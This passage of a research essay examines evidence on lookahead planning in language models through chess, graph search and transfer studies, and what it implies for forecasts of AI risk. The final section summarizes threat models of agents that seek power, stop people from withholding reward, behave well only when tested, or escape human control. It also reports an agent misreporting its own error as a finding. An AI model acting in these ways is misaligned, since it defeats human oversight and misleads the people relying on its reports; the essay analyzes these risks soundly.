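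The difference may come partly from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they tested the new words, which could have hidden a small contribution from those words. Their automatic method for finding rhyme activations also missed some. In both studies, larger models planned more, but only over short distances. In Gemma 2 9B, which Maar and colleagues examined in detail, the planned rhyme mostly influenced words near the end of the line.

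Choosing a rhyme is also less demanding than choosing a chess move. The writer picks a word to end on and adjusts a few words to lead up to it, but doesn't have to deal with an opponent or compare the outcomes of several possible continuations.

There is less evidence of long-range planning in reasoning traces. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used activations to predict the next eight tokens of a model's reasoning. Beyond the next two tokens, the five best guesses included the right token at most half the time. Predictions stayed accurate further ahead in tasks whose written solutions follow a regular pattern, but this may not count as planning by Hanna and Ameisen's standard.

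### What one forward pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run in sequence. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow can't fit into one forward pass. Written reasoning relaxes this limit because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can spread a calculation over 1,000 passes, using the text to store intermediate results.

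The limit isn't simply one step per layer, because a layer can process many parts of a problem at once. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied whether a network can tell if a path joins two points in a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do so if no two connected points are more than

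3^L

links apart. Each layer can triple the distance covered by joining shorter paths into longer ones, so two layers can handle 9 links and three can handle 27.

Minimax has no obvious shortcut of this kind, because it alternates between taking the highest and the lowest value from one ply to the next. The number of positions also grows exponentially with depth, so a network of fixed size would have to leave most of them out.

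Ruoss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of layers matters in chess. They trained small networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. More layers may give a network room for more steps of calculation, but the drop at four layers means something other than the number of available steps must also affect the results.

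### Whether networks learn to search graphs

A network may be able to represent a method that training never leads it to find. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find paths in graphs. With suitable training examples, the networks learned to track the set of points reachable from each point, for all points at once, and to extend these sets layer by layer. The task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and neither adding parameters nor letting the networks write out steps solved the problem.

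The type of graph matters too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids, while networks trained on separate chains of points failed to generalize to new chains. Ye and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the choice of training examples. A network learns the correct method from graphs within its capacity, while training on larger ones pushes it towards a crude rule based on how many links each point has.

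Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps language models can plan without writing anything. They used graphs in which several branches of equal length extend from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's links and the endpoint of one branch, and has to name the first point on the path from the centre to that endpoint. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole branch.

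| Model and conditions | Most steps with better-than-chance results |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples but no training | 7 |
| Best models trained on shorter branches, then tested on longer ones | 8 |
| Models trained to write out each step | 20, the most tested |

These figures are generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing at one of the five branch counts. The task is also easier than search in a game, because a solver can work backwards from the end of the branch with only one link to follow at each point. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may reach further.

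The main obstacle seems to be discovering the method. None of the models learned to solve six-step problems by training on them directly, but some that had trained on shorter problems could solve them. Xu and colleagues trained each model on problems of one length and rewarded only the final answer, so a model learned nothing from tracing four of six steps correctly. Saparov and colleagues mixed short and long problems, which let a network extend a method it had already learned, and their small transformers could plan at least 15 steps in one pass. Training can also encourage lookahead more directly. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), models learned to run their activations several steps ahead before choosing a token, which improved their results in Sudoku and similar puzzles.

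Leela's network learned to match the results of a search for each position, an unusually direct form of training that favored any internal calculation that predicts what a search will find. General language models learn from a much wider range of material, little of which rewards silent lookahead in a game. Jenner and colleagues caution that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. The results show that a transformer can learn some lookahead, but not that GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 has done so. A direct test would repeat the replacement experiment on an open-weight language model as it names a chess move without written reasoning.

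## Training in one domain and testing in another

Researchers test transfer directly by training people or models in one domain and measuring whether they improve in another. If they do, the next step is to find out what carried over. Someone who does better in mathematics after playing games may have picked up a habit, such as listing cases or checking an answer. They may have learned something both domains use, or they may search further ahead.

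### Chess lessons and chess players

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined studies of whether chess lessons help children at school. The average benefit was small, at 0.34 standard deviations, according to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025).

This benefit may not come from chess, because children who start any new activity with an enthusiastic teacher may try harder in tests. To rule this out, a study needs an active control group, which spends the same time on another new activity. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis lacked one. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* describes two experiments in which some children learned chess and others learned checkers or Go. The chess groups did not do significantly better in mathematics than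 the other children. This agrees with Gobet and Sala's later estimate that cognitive training has no far-transfer effect once placebo effects are taken into account.

Adult chess players score higher than other people on tests related to intelligence, by 0.49 standard deviations on average. Campitelli and colleagues argue that such tests have little in common with chess, and that tasks more like chess should show a larger difference. They compared 25 strong Argentine players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students of similar age.

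One task was the Tower of London, in which people work out how to move balls between pegs to match a target. The players solved 97.6% of the problems and the students 72.0%, a difference of 1.23 standard deviations. Another was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The players answered 69.4% of these questions correctly and the students 25.2%, a difference of 1.54 standard deviations.

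Campitelli and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether chess caused these differences. People who are already good at planning may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. Patient people may be too, since the players chose a larger payment later over a smaller one now about twice as often as the students did.

Patience may also explain part of the result on the planning task. In an earlier study by Josef Unterrainer and colleagues, chess players did better than non-players on the Tower of London but spent much longer planning. When the researchers limited planning time in a second study, the players' advantage was only 0.25 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. Players may be more willing to think before they act, or they may search better but need time for it. The reflection test favors the first explanation, because it requires hardly any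 search and the players' advantage was at least as large there.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Researchers studying language models can avoid the problem of who chooses to learn chess by training copies of the same model in different ways. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which has not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They trained two others by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. A larger Qwen model wrote the examples, with extended reasoning for one copy and without it for the other.

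| Test | Original model | Supervised, with extended reasoning | Supervised, without it | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

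The programming scores are good evidence of transfer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points, while both supervised copies got worse. The supervised copies also lost much of their ability to follow instructions and answer questions about a conversation.

ACPBench, which tests reasoning about actions and plans, comes closest to a test of lookahead. All three copies improved greatly on it, the one trained by reinforcement learning slightly less than the others. But the copy with the highest planning score had barely improved at mathematics, so getting better at mathematics can't explain most of the planning gains. The original model may often have failed to answer in the required format, which any of the three kinds of training could have corrected.

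This also affects how Huan and colleagues summarize transfer. Their Transferability Index is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the original score, so a test with a very low starting score has a large influence. The index for other reasoning tasks averages four tests: the programming, science and planning tests in the table, and a set of medical questions. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the planning test alone accounts for about 87% of the relative gain, so a high index is weak evidence of broad transfer.

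Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models. Across different sizes and designs, those trained by reinforcement learning generally transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the effect of the training method.

To see what each method had changed, the researchers looked for tokens in the trained models' answers that the original model would have ranked differently. In a resignation email to a boss, they found 14 such tokens after reinforcement learning and 158 after supervised training with extended reasoning. The 158 included "Wait" six times, along with "Another" and "Alternatively". The supervised model had learned to reconsider every step, and did so even in a task that didn't need it.

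The experiment did not test models on board games, so it does not show whether training on mathematics would make a model search deeper in them.

### From games to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite direction more directly. It trained models by self-play, with the same model playing both sides of a game and receiving a reward only when the game ended. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, in which each player holds one of three cards and a hand lasts at most three actions. The models then took eight tests, six of mathematics and two of science and general knowledge.

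For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Average before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

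The training contained no problems from these tests, so the gains count as transfer. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result from ViGaL, in which training on visual games also improved performance in mathematics.

The gains probably don't come from deeper lookahead. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games. A Kuhn poker player has to allow for a card they can't see, but has very few moves to look ahead to.

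Liu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 look for three patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, models worked through cases one at a time in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. In poker this might mean comparing the outcomes of folding and calling, and in mathematics trying n = 0, n = 1 and so on in an equation. Calculating expected values was less useful outside games, appearing in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

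These percentages don't prove that the habits came from the games or that they caused the better scores, but a failure during training gives some further support. Going first or second can make a game easier to win, so the researchers subtracted from each reward the average reward for that role in that game. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With it, the average rose from 40% to 47%. The games seem to help only if the model keeps writing out its reasoning.

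The opponent also mattered. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against random moves. Training against a fixed model helped only until the learner found ways to exploit that opponent. These controls are evidence against the idea that any reward would have improved the scores. That was a concern because other researchers have found that even meaningless rewards can improve some models' mathematics.

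But the controls don't exclude the possibility that practice at reasoning and giving a valid answer brought out knowledge the model already had. Models without instruction training often have knowledge that doesn't show in their first answers. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program moving at random won 24.5%. After self-play on all three games, the model won 59.5% across a set of six games, compared with 57.6% for the standard instruction-trained version without this self-play. Much of the improvement may therefore be what ordinary instruction training would have provided.

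The gains on the other models fit this explanation. The two that had already received instruction or reasoning training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, while the three base models gained 8 to 10.5. A developer with a strong reasoning model should therefore expect much smaller gains from such training than the base models had.

### Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles

Games that require more lookahead may also require more knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of training that works in mathematics also works in chess. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. For each position, they gave the model a description of the board and a list of every legal move, and asked it to consider the opponent's likely responses.

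For each position, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The total reward was

r = r_move + 0.1 · r_format + 0.1 · r_English

where the last two terms are 1 if the answer follows the required format and is in English, and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared two versions of r_move. The sparse version gives 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other. If all eight answers name wrong moves, this version can't tell the model which was closest. The dense version uses the network of Ruoss and colleagues to estimate the chance of winning after the move. A move that leaves a 67% chance of winning earns 0.67, so the model can learn from the difference between a slightly inferior move and a disaster.

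The dense reward generally worked better than the sparse one, which failed completely for two of the three models. Dense rewards also produced better results than supervised training on the correct moves alone. But every model stopped improving once it solved 25% to 30% of the test puzzles, well below the 60% to 80% that Hwang and colleagues give for human experts. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right.

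Better examples of reasoning didn't help. The researchers trained two of the models on 1,000 explanations by OpenAI's o3, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Both models wrote more thorough analyses, but the Qwen model reached a similar limit and the Llama model did worse than before.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the original models could write down the resulting position even once. The best of them picked the better of two moves 53.7% of the time, which is close to guessing. When the researchers removed the list of legal moves from the prompt, the models learned almost nothing from the training.

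In one of their examples, a trained Qwen model could have captured an undefended rook. Its written analysis was laid out as a comparison of the legal moves, but it referred to two queens when White had only one, and it wasn't a real search because it mentioned no particular reply by Black. The model then used its queen to capture a pawn defended by another pawn and a rook. Looking one ply further would have shown that this loses the queen.

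It is plausible that missing knowledge caused the limit, but the tests of the original models don't prove it. The position test required an exact string of symbols, so a model with a mostly correct board would still score zero. Training also lasted only 150 steps. A better test is to give a model more chess knowledge and see whether reinforcement learning then works.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

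Two groups have since done this. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, used Stockfish to find the best line in each puzzle. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash this line, along with hints about the tactic involved, and asked it to explain the solution as if discovering it. They trained their 4-billion-parameter model, C1, on about 39,000 of these explanations.

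Before training, the model solved almost none of the 900 test puzzles. It solved 40.9% after supervised training and 48.1% after reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the correct move and 0 otherwise. The same kind of reward failed for two of Hwang and colleagues' models, so a model seems to need enough knowledge to find some correct answers before such a reward can improve it. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable because C1 only had to find the first move.

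C1's score rose with the amount of chess material, from about 20% with 8,000 explanations to 30% with 16,000 and 41% with 39,000. Its answers averaged 178 tokens, compared with 12,193 for GPT-5, which solved 76.7% of the puzzles. Tang and colleagues compare C1's short answers to the way people solve puzzles, by recognizing patterns and calculating a few precise lines.

Reinforcement learning raised C1's score on the easiest puzzles from 51% to 65%, but its score on the hardest fell from 26% to 22%. There were only 100 puzzles at each level, so the fall may be due to chance. There is no sign that reinforcement learning helped in the positions most likely to need deep calculation.

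*Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025) compared several kinds of training material on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, applying reinforcement learning after supervised training on each kind. Some examples gave only the best move. Others gave the best line for four to six plies and how much it would change Stockfish's evaluation. Others were factual questions about the board, such as which piece threatens a given square.

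Training on best moves or best lines worked well. Training on factual questions did no better than training on selected answers from another language model, so accurate knowledge of the board was not enough without examples that connect positions with good moves. The final model outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B on several chess tasks.

Training on best moves and training on best lines produced similar scores but different reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on best moves often wrote an analysis that didn't match the move it then chose. The model trained on best lines was much more consistent. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first model's move was already determined before it wrote the analysis, which served only to justify the move, while the second model had learned how positions change and how good they are. They used another language model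 to judge consistency, but did not test whether changing the written lines also changed the move, so the result doesn't show that the lines determined the moves.

Skills learned from chess puzzles didn't carry over well to complete games. Dionisopoulos and colleagues' model played poorly against o3, perhaps because its training contained few openings. When Bhaskar and colleagues tested C1 in complete games against chess programs, it lost all 32. Even in positions from human games, its first move avoided a mistake only 38.8% of the time. If training on puzzles improves the rest of chess so little, a gain on puzzles is weak evidence that planning will improve in other domains.

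### Teaching search itself

Researchers can also teach search directly rather than rely on it to emerge from rewards. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. The model learned to list legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and write down the new position. It updated the position correctly 99.6% of the time on randomly generated chess boards unlike those in real games, so it had the knowledge that Hwang and colleagues' models lacked.

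In one set of experiments, an ordinary program ran the search and the model supplied the moves, positions and evaluations. The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which runs repeated simulations. Each simulation follows a promising line of moves to a new position, evaluates that position and uses the result to update the values of the earlier moves.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
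|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Search also made the model stronger in the other three games. The chess ratings are rough because Schultz and colleagues based them on Stockfish's ratings in fast games, which the model with search would be too slow to play. Comparisons between rows are more reliable, and they show that search helps even a model that already judges positions very well. But the outside program decides which lines to extend and carries the values back, so these results aren't evidence that the model can do either itself.

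The researchers therefore also trained the model to write out the whole search. They converted minimax trees with Stockfish evaluations into text, which made up 40% of the examples in a further round of training. The prompt specified how many moves to consider and how many plies to search. In a single response, the model wrote out the positions and their values, passed the values back up the tree and chose a move. Its tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of the positions tested.

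The model played better when prompted for a larger search tree. In one published example, it first ranked a move to d6 highest, but after following its three best moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. In four-in-a-row, Chen and colleagues found that general models' moves could mostly be predicted without the deeper lines the models wrote. Schultz and colleagues' result suggests that this is due to how those models were trained, since a language model can use a written search if it is trained to do so.

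This model learned search itself, but only in games that appeared in its training. It cannot use ordinary language, so nobody could ask it to apply minimax to a new game from a written description. That test would be the natural next experiment.

Written examples of search don't always make good training material. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also generated examples of alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips lines of play that can't affect the decision. These examples described candidate moves, replies and evaluations in sentences and contained no factual errors. Yet the model trained on them did worse than the one trained on selected answers from another language model. The researchers attribute this to the repetitive wording, which left fewer informative tokens in each example. Search may also have been much easier for Schultz and colleagues' model to learn because it could already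 track and evaluate positions.

### A chess network inside a language model

QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues released in October 2026, gets much of its chess knowledge from a version of Leela's network. That network processes the board, and a 3-billion-parameter language model writes the explanation. Added connections let the language model use Leela's activations at many of its layers.

In the first stage of training, both networks stayed fixed, and only some new chess tokens and the connections between the networks changed. The model answered questions about where the pieces stood and what they could do, then similar questions about the position after one to eight further moves. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote explanations for 15,000 positions, and the model learned from the explanations that contained no illegal moves or mistakes. The seven rounds of training that raised its rating to 2697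 came after this.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the importance of the first stage by leaving parts of it out:

| Version before the seven rounds | Rating | First moves without a mistake in tactical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Without the questions about the board | 514 | 1.3% |

The version without Leela's network never went through the seven later rounds, so its rating of 514 should be compared with 1782. A rating of 514 also appears to be the lowest the test can give, because C1 received it after losing every game. The true difference could therefore be larger than the difference in ratings.

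The version without Leela's network still received the board as text and answered the same questions about it, but those exercises evidently did not teach a small language model to play well. Leela's network was not enough by itself either, because the language model first had to learn to interpret the network's activations. Most of QUEEN's early strength therefore depends on chess knowledge the language model lacked.

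In the seven later rounds, QUEEN learned from the results of short searches, which could gradually become part of its immediate judgement. Its later performance is consistent with this, because its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is larger in choosing a move than in working out what follows. In 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's first move avoided mistakes 97.1% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than Sol's. Its whole line was free of mistakes 66.6% of the time, 5 points more often than Sol's.

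Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN copies the move Leela prefers. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, QUEEN's choice differed from Leela's 53.8% of the time. This rules out exact copying, but small differences in judgement would lead to different choices in such positions. A comparison in positions with one clearly best move would be more informative.

General reasoning from a leading model doesn't seem essential. In another version, the researchers replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with simple templates filled in from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation rules. This version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the original at the same point. Both versions relied on Leela's network and on Stockfish to filter their training examples. To use the same method in an unfamiliar game, someone would first have to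 build programs that play it well.

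## What the evidence implies for forecasts of risk from AI agents

People who forecast risk from AI agents seldom measure lookahead. They infer from rising benchmark scores that general planning ability is rising too, and from this that agents will become able to pursue long and harmful courses of action. The experiments with games provide evidence mainly about the first inference, but forecasts also depend on the second.

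Planning is central to several accounts of risk from AI agents. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) focuses on systems that combine advanced capabilities with "agentic planning" and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A strategically aware system understands what it could gain from power over people and its surroundings. A system with both could work out that money, computing power or freedom from supervision would help it reach almost any objective.

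Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, describe "long-term planning agents", which prefer the plan they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. If the goal is to receive reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to stop people from ever withholding it. It might also behave well whenever it recognized a safety test. Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests can't establish that these agents are safe, and that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists carrying out long-term plans among the abilities a system would need to escape human control.

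These arguments cover what an agent with enough foresight might do, but not how to detect that foresight from a score. Forecasters often extrapolate trends instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, less than a year away.

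### Do scores in different domains rise together?

They mostly do, which makes it possible to summarize a model's results in one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as its aggregate measure of language model capability, combines scores from many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

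where α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because Epoch AI fits all these values together, it can compare models that took different tests. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 at 150 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.

The index's formula assumes each model has a single level of ability, so the index can't be evidence that such an ability exists. It would produce one number per model even if ability in maths and planning were unrelated. Models with similar totals have different strengths, as Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164, while Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record.

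Two studies tested whether a common factor explains language models' scores on different tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for much of this pattern. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Neither study included board games or long agent tasks, so we can't tell from them whether planning belongs to a general factor.

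Even a strong general factor would not show that improving one skill improves another. Suppose a model's skill in maths is S + e₁ and its skill in games is S + e₂, where S reflects the data, computing power and effort its developer put into the model as a whole, and e₁ and e₂ reflect training specific to each domain. Suppose also that S, e₁ and e₂ are uncorrelated. If S has a variance of 4 across models and e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two skills is 4/5, or 0.8. Yet extra training in maths would raise only e₁ and leave skill in games unchanged.

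The same thing seems to happen in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, yet the training studies that Gobet and Sala combined found no far transfer. Correlations between benchmark scores can therefore help a forecaster guess how the next model will score on an untested benchmark, as long as developers keep improving many skills at once. They are much less useful for predicting the scores of a model whose developer has concentrated on mathematics and code.

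Performance in games only partly follows the general trend. Epoch AI created its chess puzzles because they "plausibly" measure planning and spatial reasoning, and scores on them rose quickly during 2026, as did scores on ARC-AGI-3. Results in full games of chess are less consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher index score than Gemini 3.1 Pro (162 compared with 155), but its chess rating is almost 600 points lower.

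The pace of improvement also differs between domains. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may have trained less for this kind of setup, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The acceleration may be limited to work that developers can most easily reward in training.

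### What a time horizon measures

Many forecasters rely on METR's time horizons instead of an average of benchmark scores, because the horizons seem closer to what an agent does. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The measure is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains.

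METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success. In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the time a task takes a person, H is the model's 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success declines on longer tasks. With k = 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are for people. It doesn't measure how long an agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

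Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 22 months. If it doubled every seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025, this would take about three and a half years.

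Progress has been faster than some forecasters expected, and they have had to revise their views. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the longest measured so far was about five hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 was soon estimated at about 12 hours, and that her prediction already felt much too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but the two can't be compared exactly because the tasks changed.

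METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but plausible systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the date of a 2,000-hour horizon by only about four months. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they are for a typical professional.

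A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were only slightly harder than tasks that took 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This distorts the early part of the trend more than the recent part, because leading models' horizons are now far past 30 minutes.

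None of these statistical checks can show whether longer horizons come from better lookahead. METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Small independent problems don't add up to a long task, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. To debug well, an agent needs memory and a sensible response to each result. It may have little use for a twenty-step plan, because it can't know the second problem until it has fixed the first.

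Other long tasks depend on an early decision whose consequences appear only much later, such as how to organize a program. These require more foresight, or enough experience to recognize a good design. METR's headline figure doesn't separate the two kinds of task, so a model could double its time horizon by remembering more of its work and making fewer mistakes, without looking any further ahead.

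GPT-5's failures suggest that it lacked something particular tasks required, which could have been knowledge, a method or the ability to plan. Its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only problem, results would have been mixed on most of these tasks.

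METR has also compared horizons across domains. It found similar exponential growth in domains other than software, but very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. This supports the idea that progress is broad, but forecasters of risk can infer little from a 27-hour horizon in software about what an agent can do today in other domains, such as negotiation or laboratory work. They need a horizon for the harmful activity itself, and nobody has published one for most such activities.

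### Results on work that programs can't grade

METR's longest-running measure uses tasks that a program can score, but people often want help with work that can't be scored this way. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results fall substantially when a person judges the whole product. Code may pass every automatic test and still be too badly organized to use.

METR's November report added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI and score philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations clearly useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

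*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result for six models tested on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the required points and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they roughly tie on Epoch AI's own index. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and reuse existing ideas, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

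A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job, because the parts it fails may be the hardest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra reported this as a major finding about the models' abilities. Choosing a sensible limit takes some foresight, but an agent could also have corrected a bad limit after looking at the empty answers. Astra's larger mistake was failing to recognize that its own limit had caused them.

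The same study shows that such limits can disappear quickly. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The authors expect AI to keep improving quickly, but doubt that success at checkable research tasks shows how close AI is to automating research. In their first tests, agents were asked to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. One round of tests can show that a gap exists, but to show that it is growing, they would need to repeat the tests with later models, as they plan to do.

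Poor results on open-ended work are at most indirect evidence of weak lookahead, because a researcher also needs taste, knowledge of the audience and a sense of which results matter. Still, they weaken the argument that long time horizons imply general planning ability. If long horizons did imply it, a model with a 27-hour horizon should be able to manage a modest research project without supervision.

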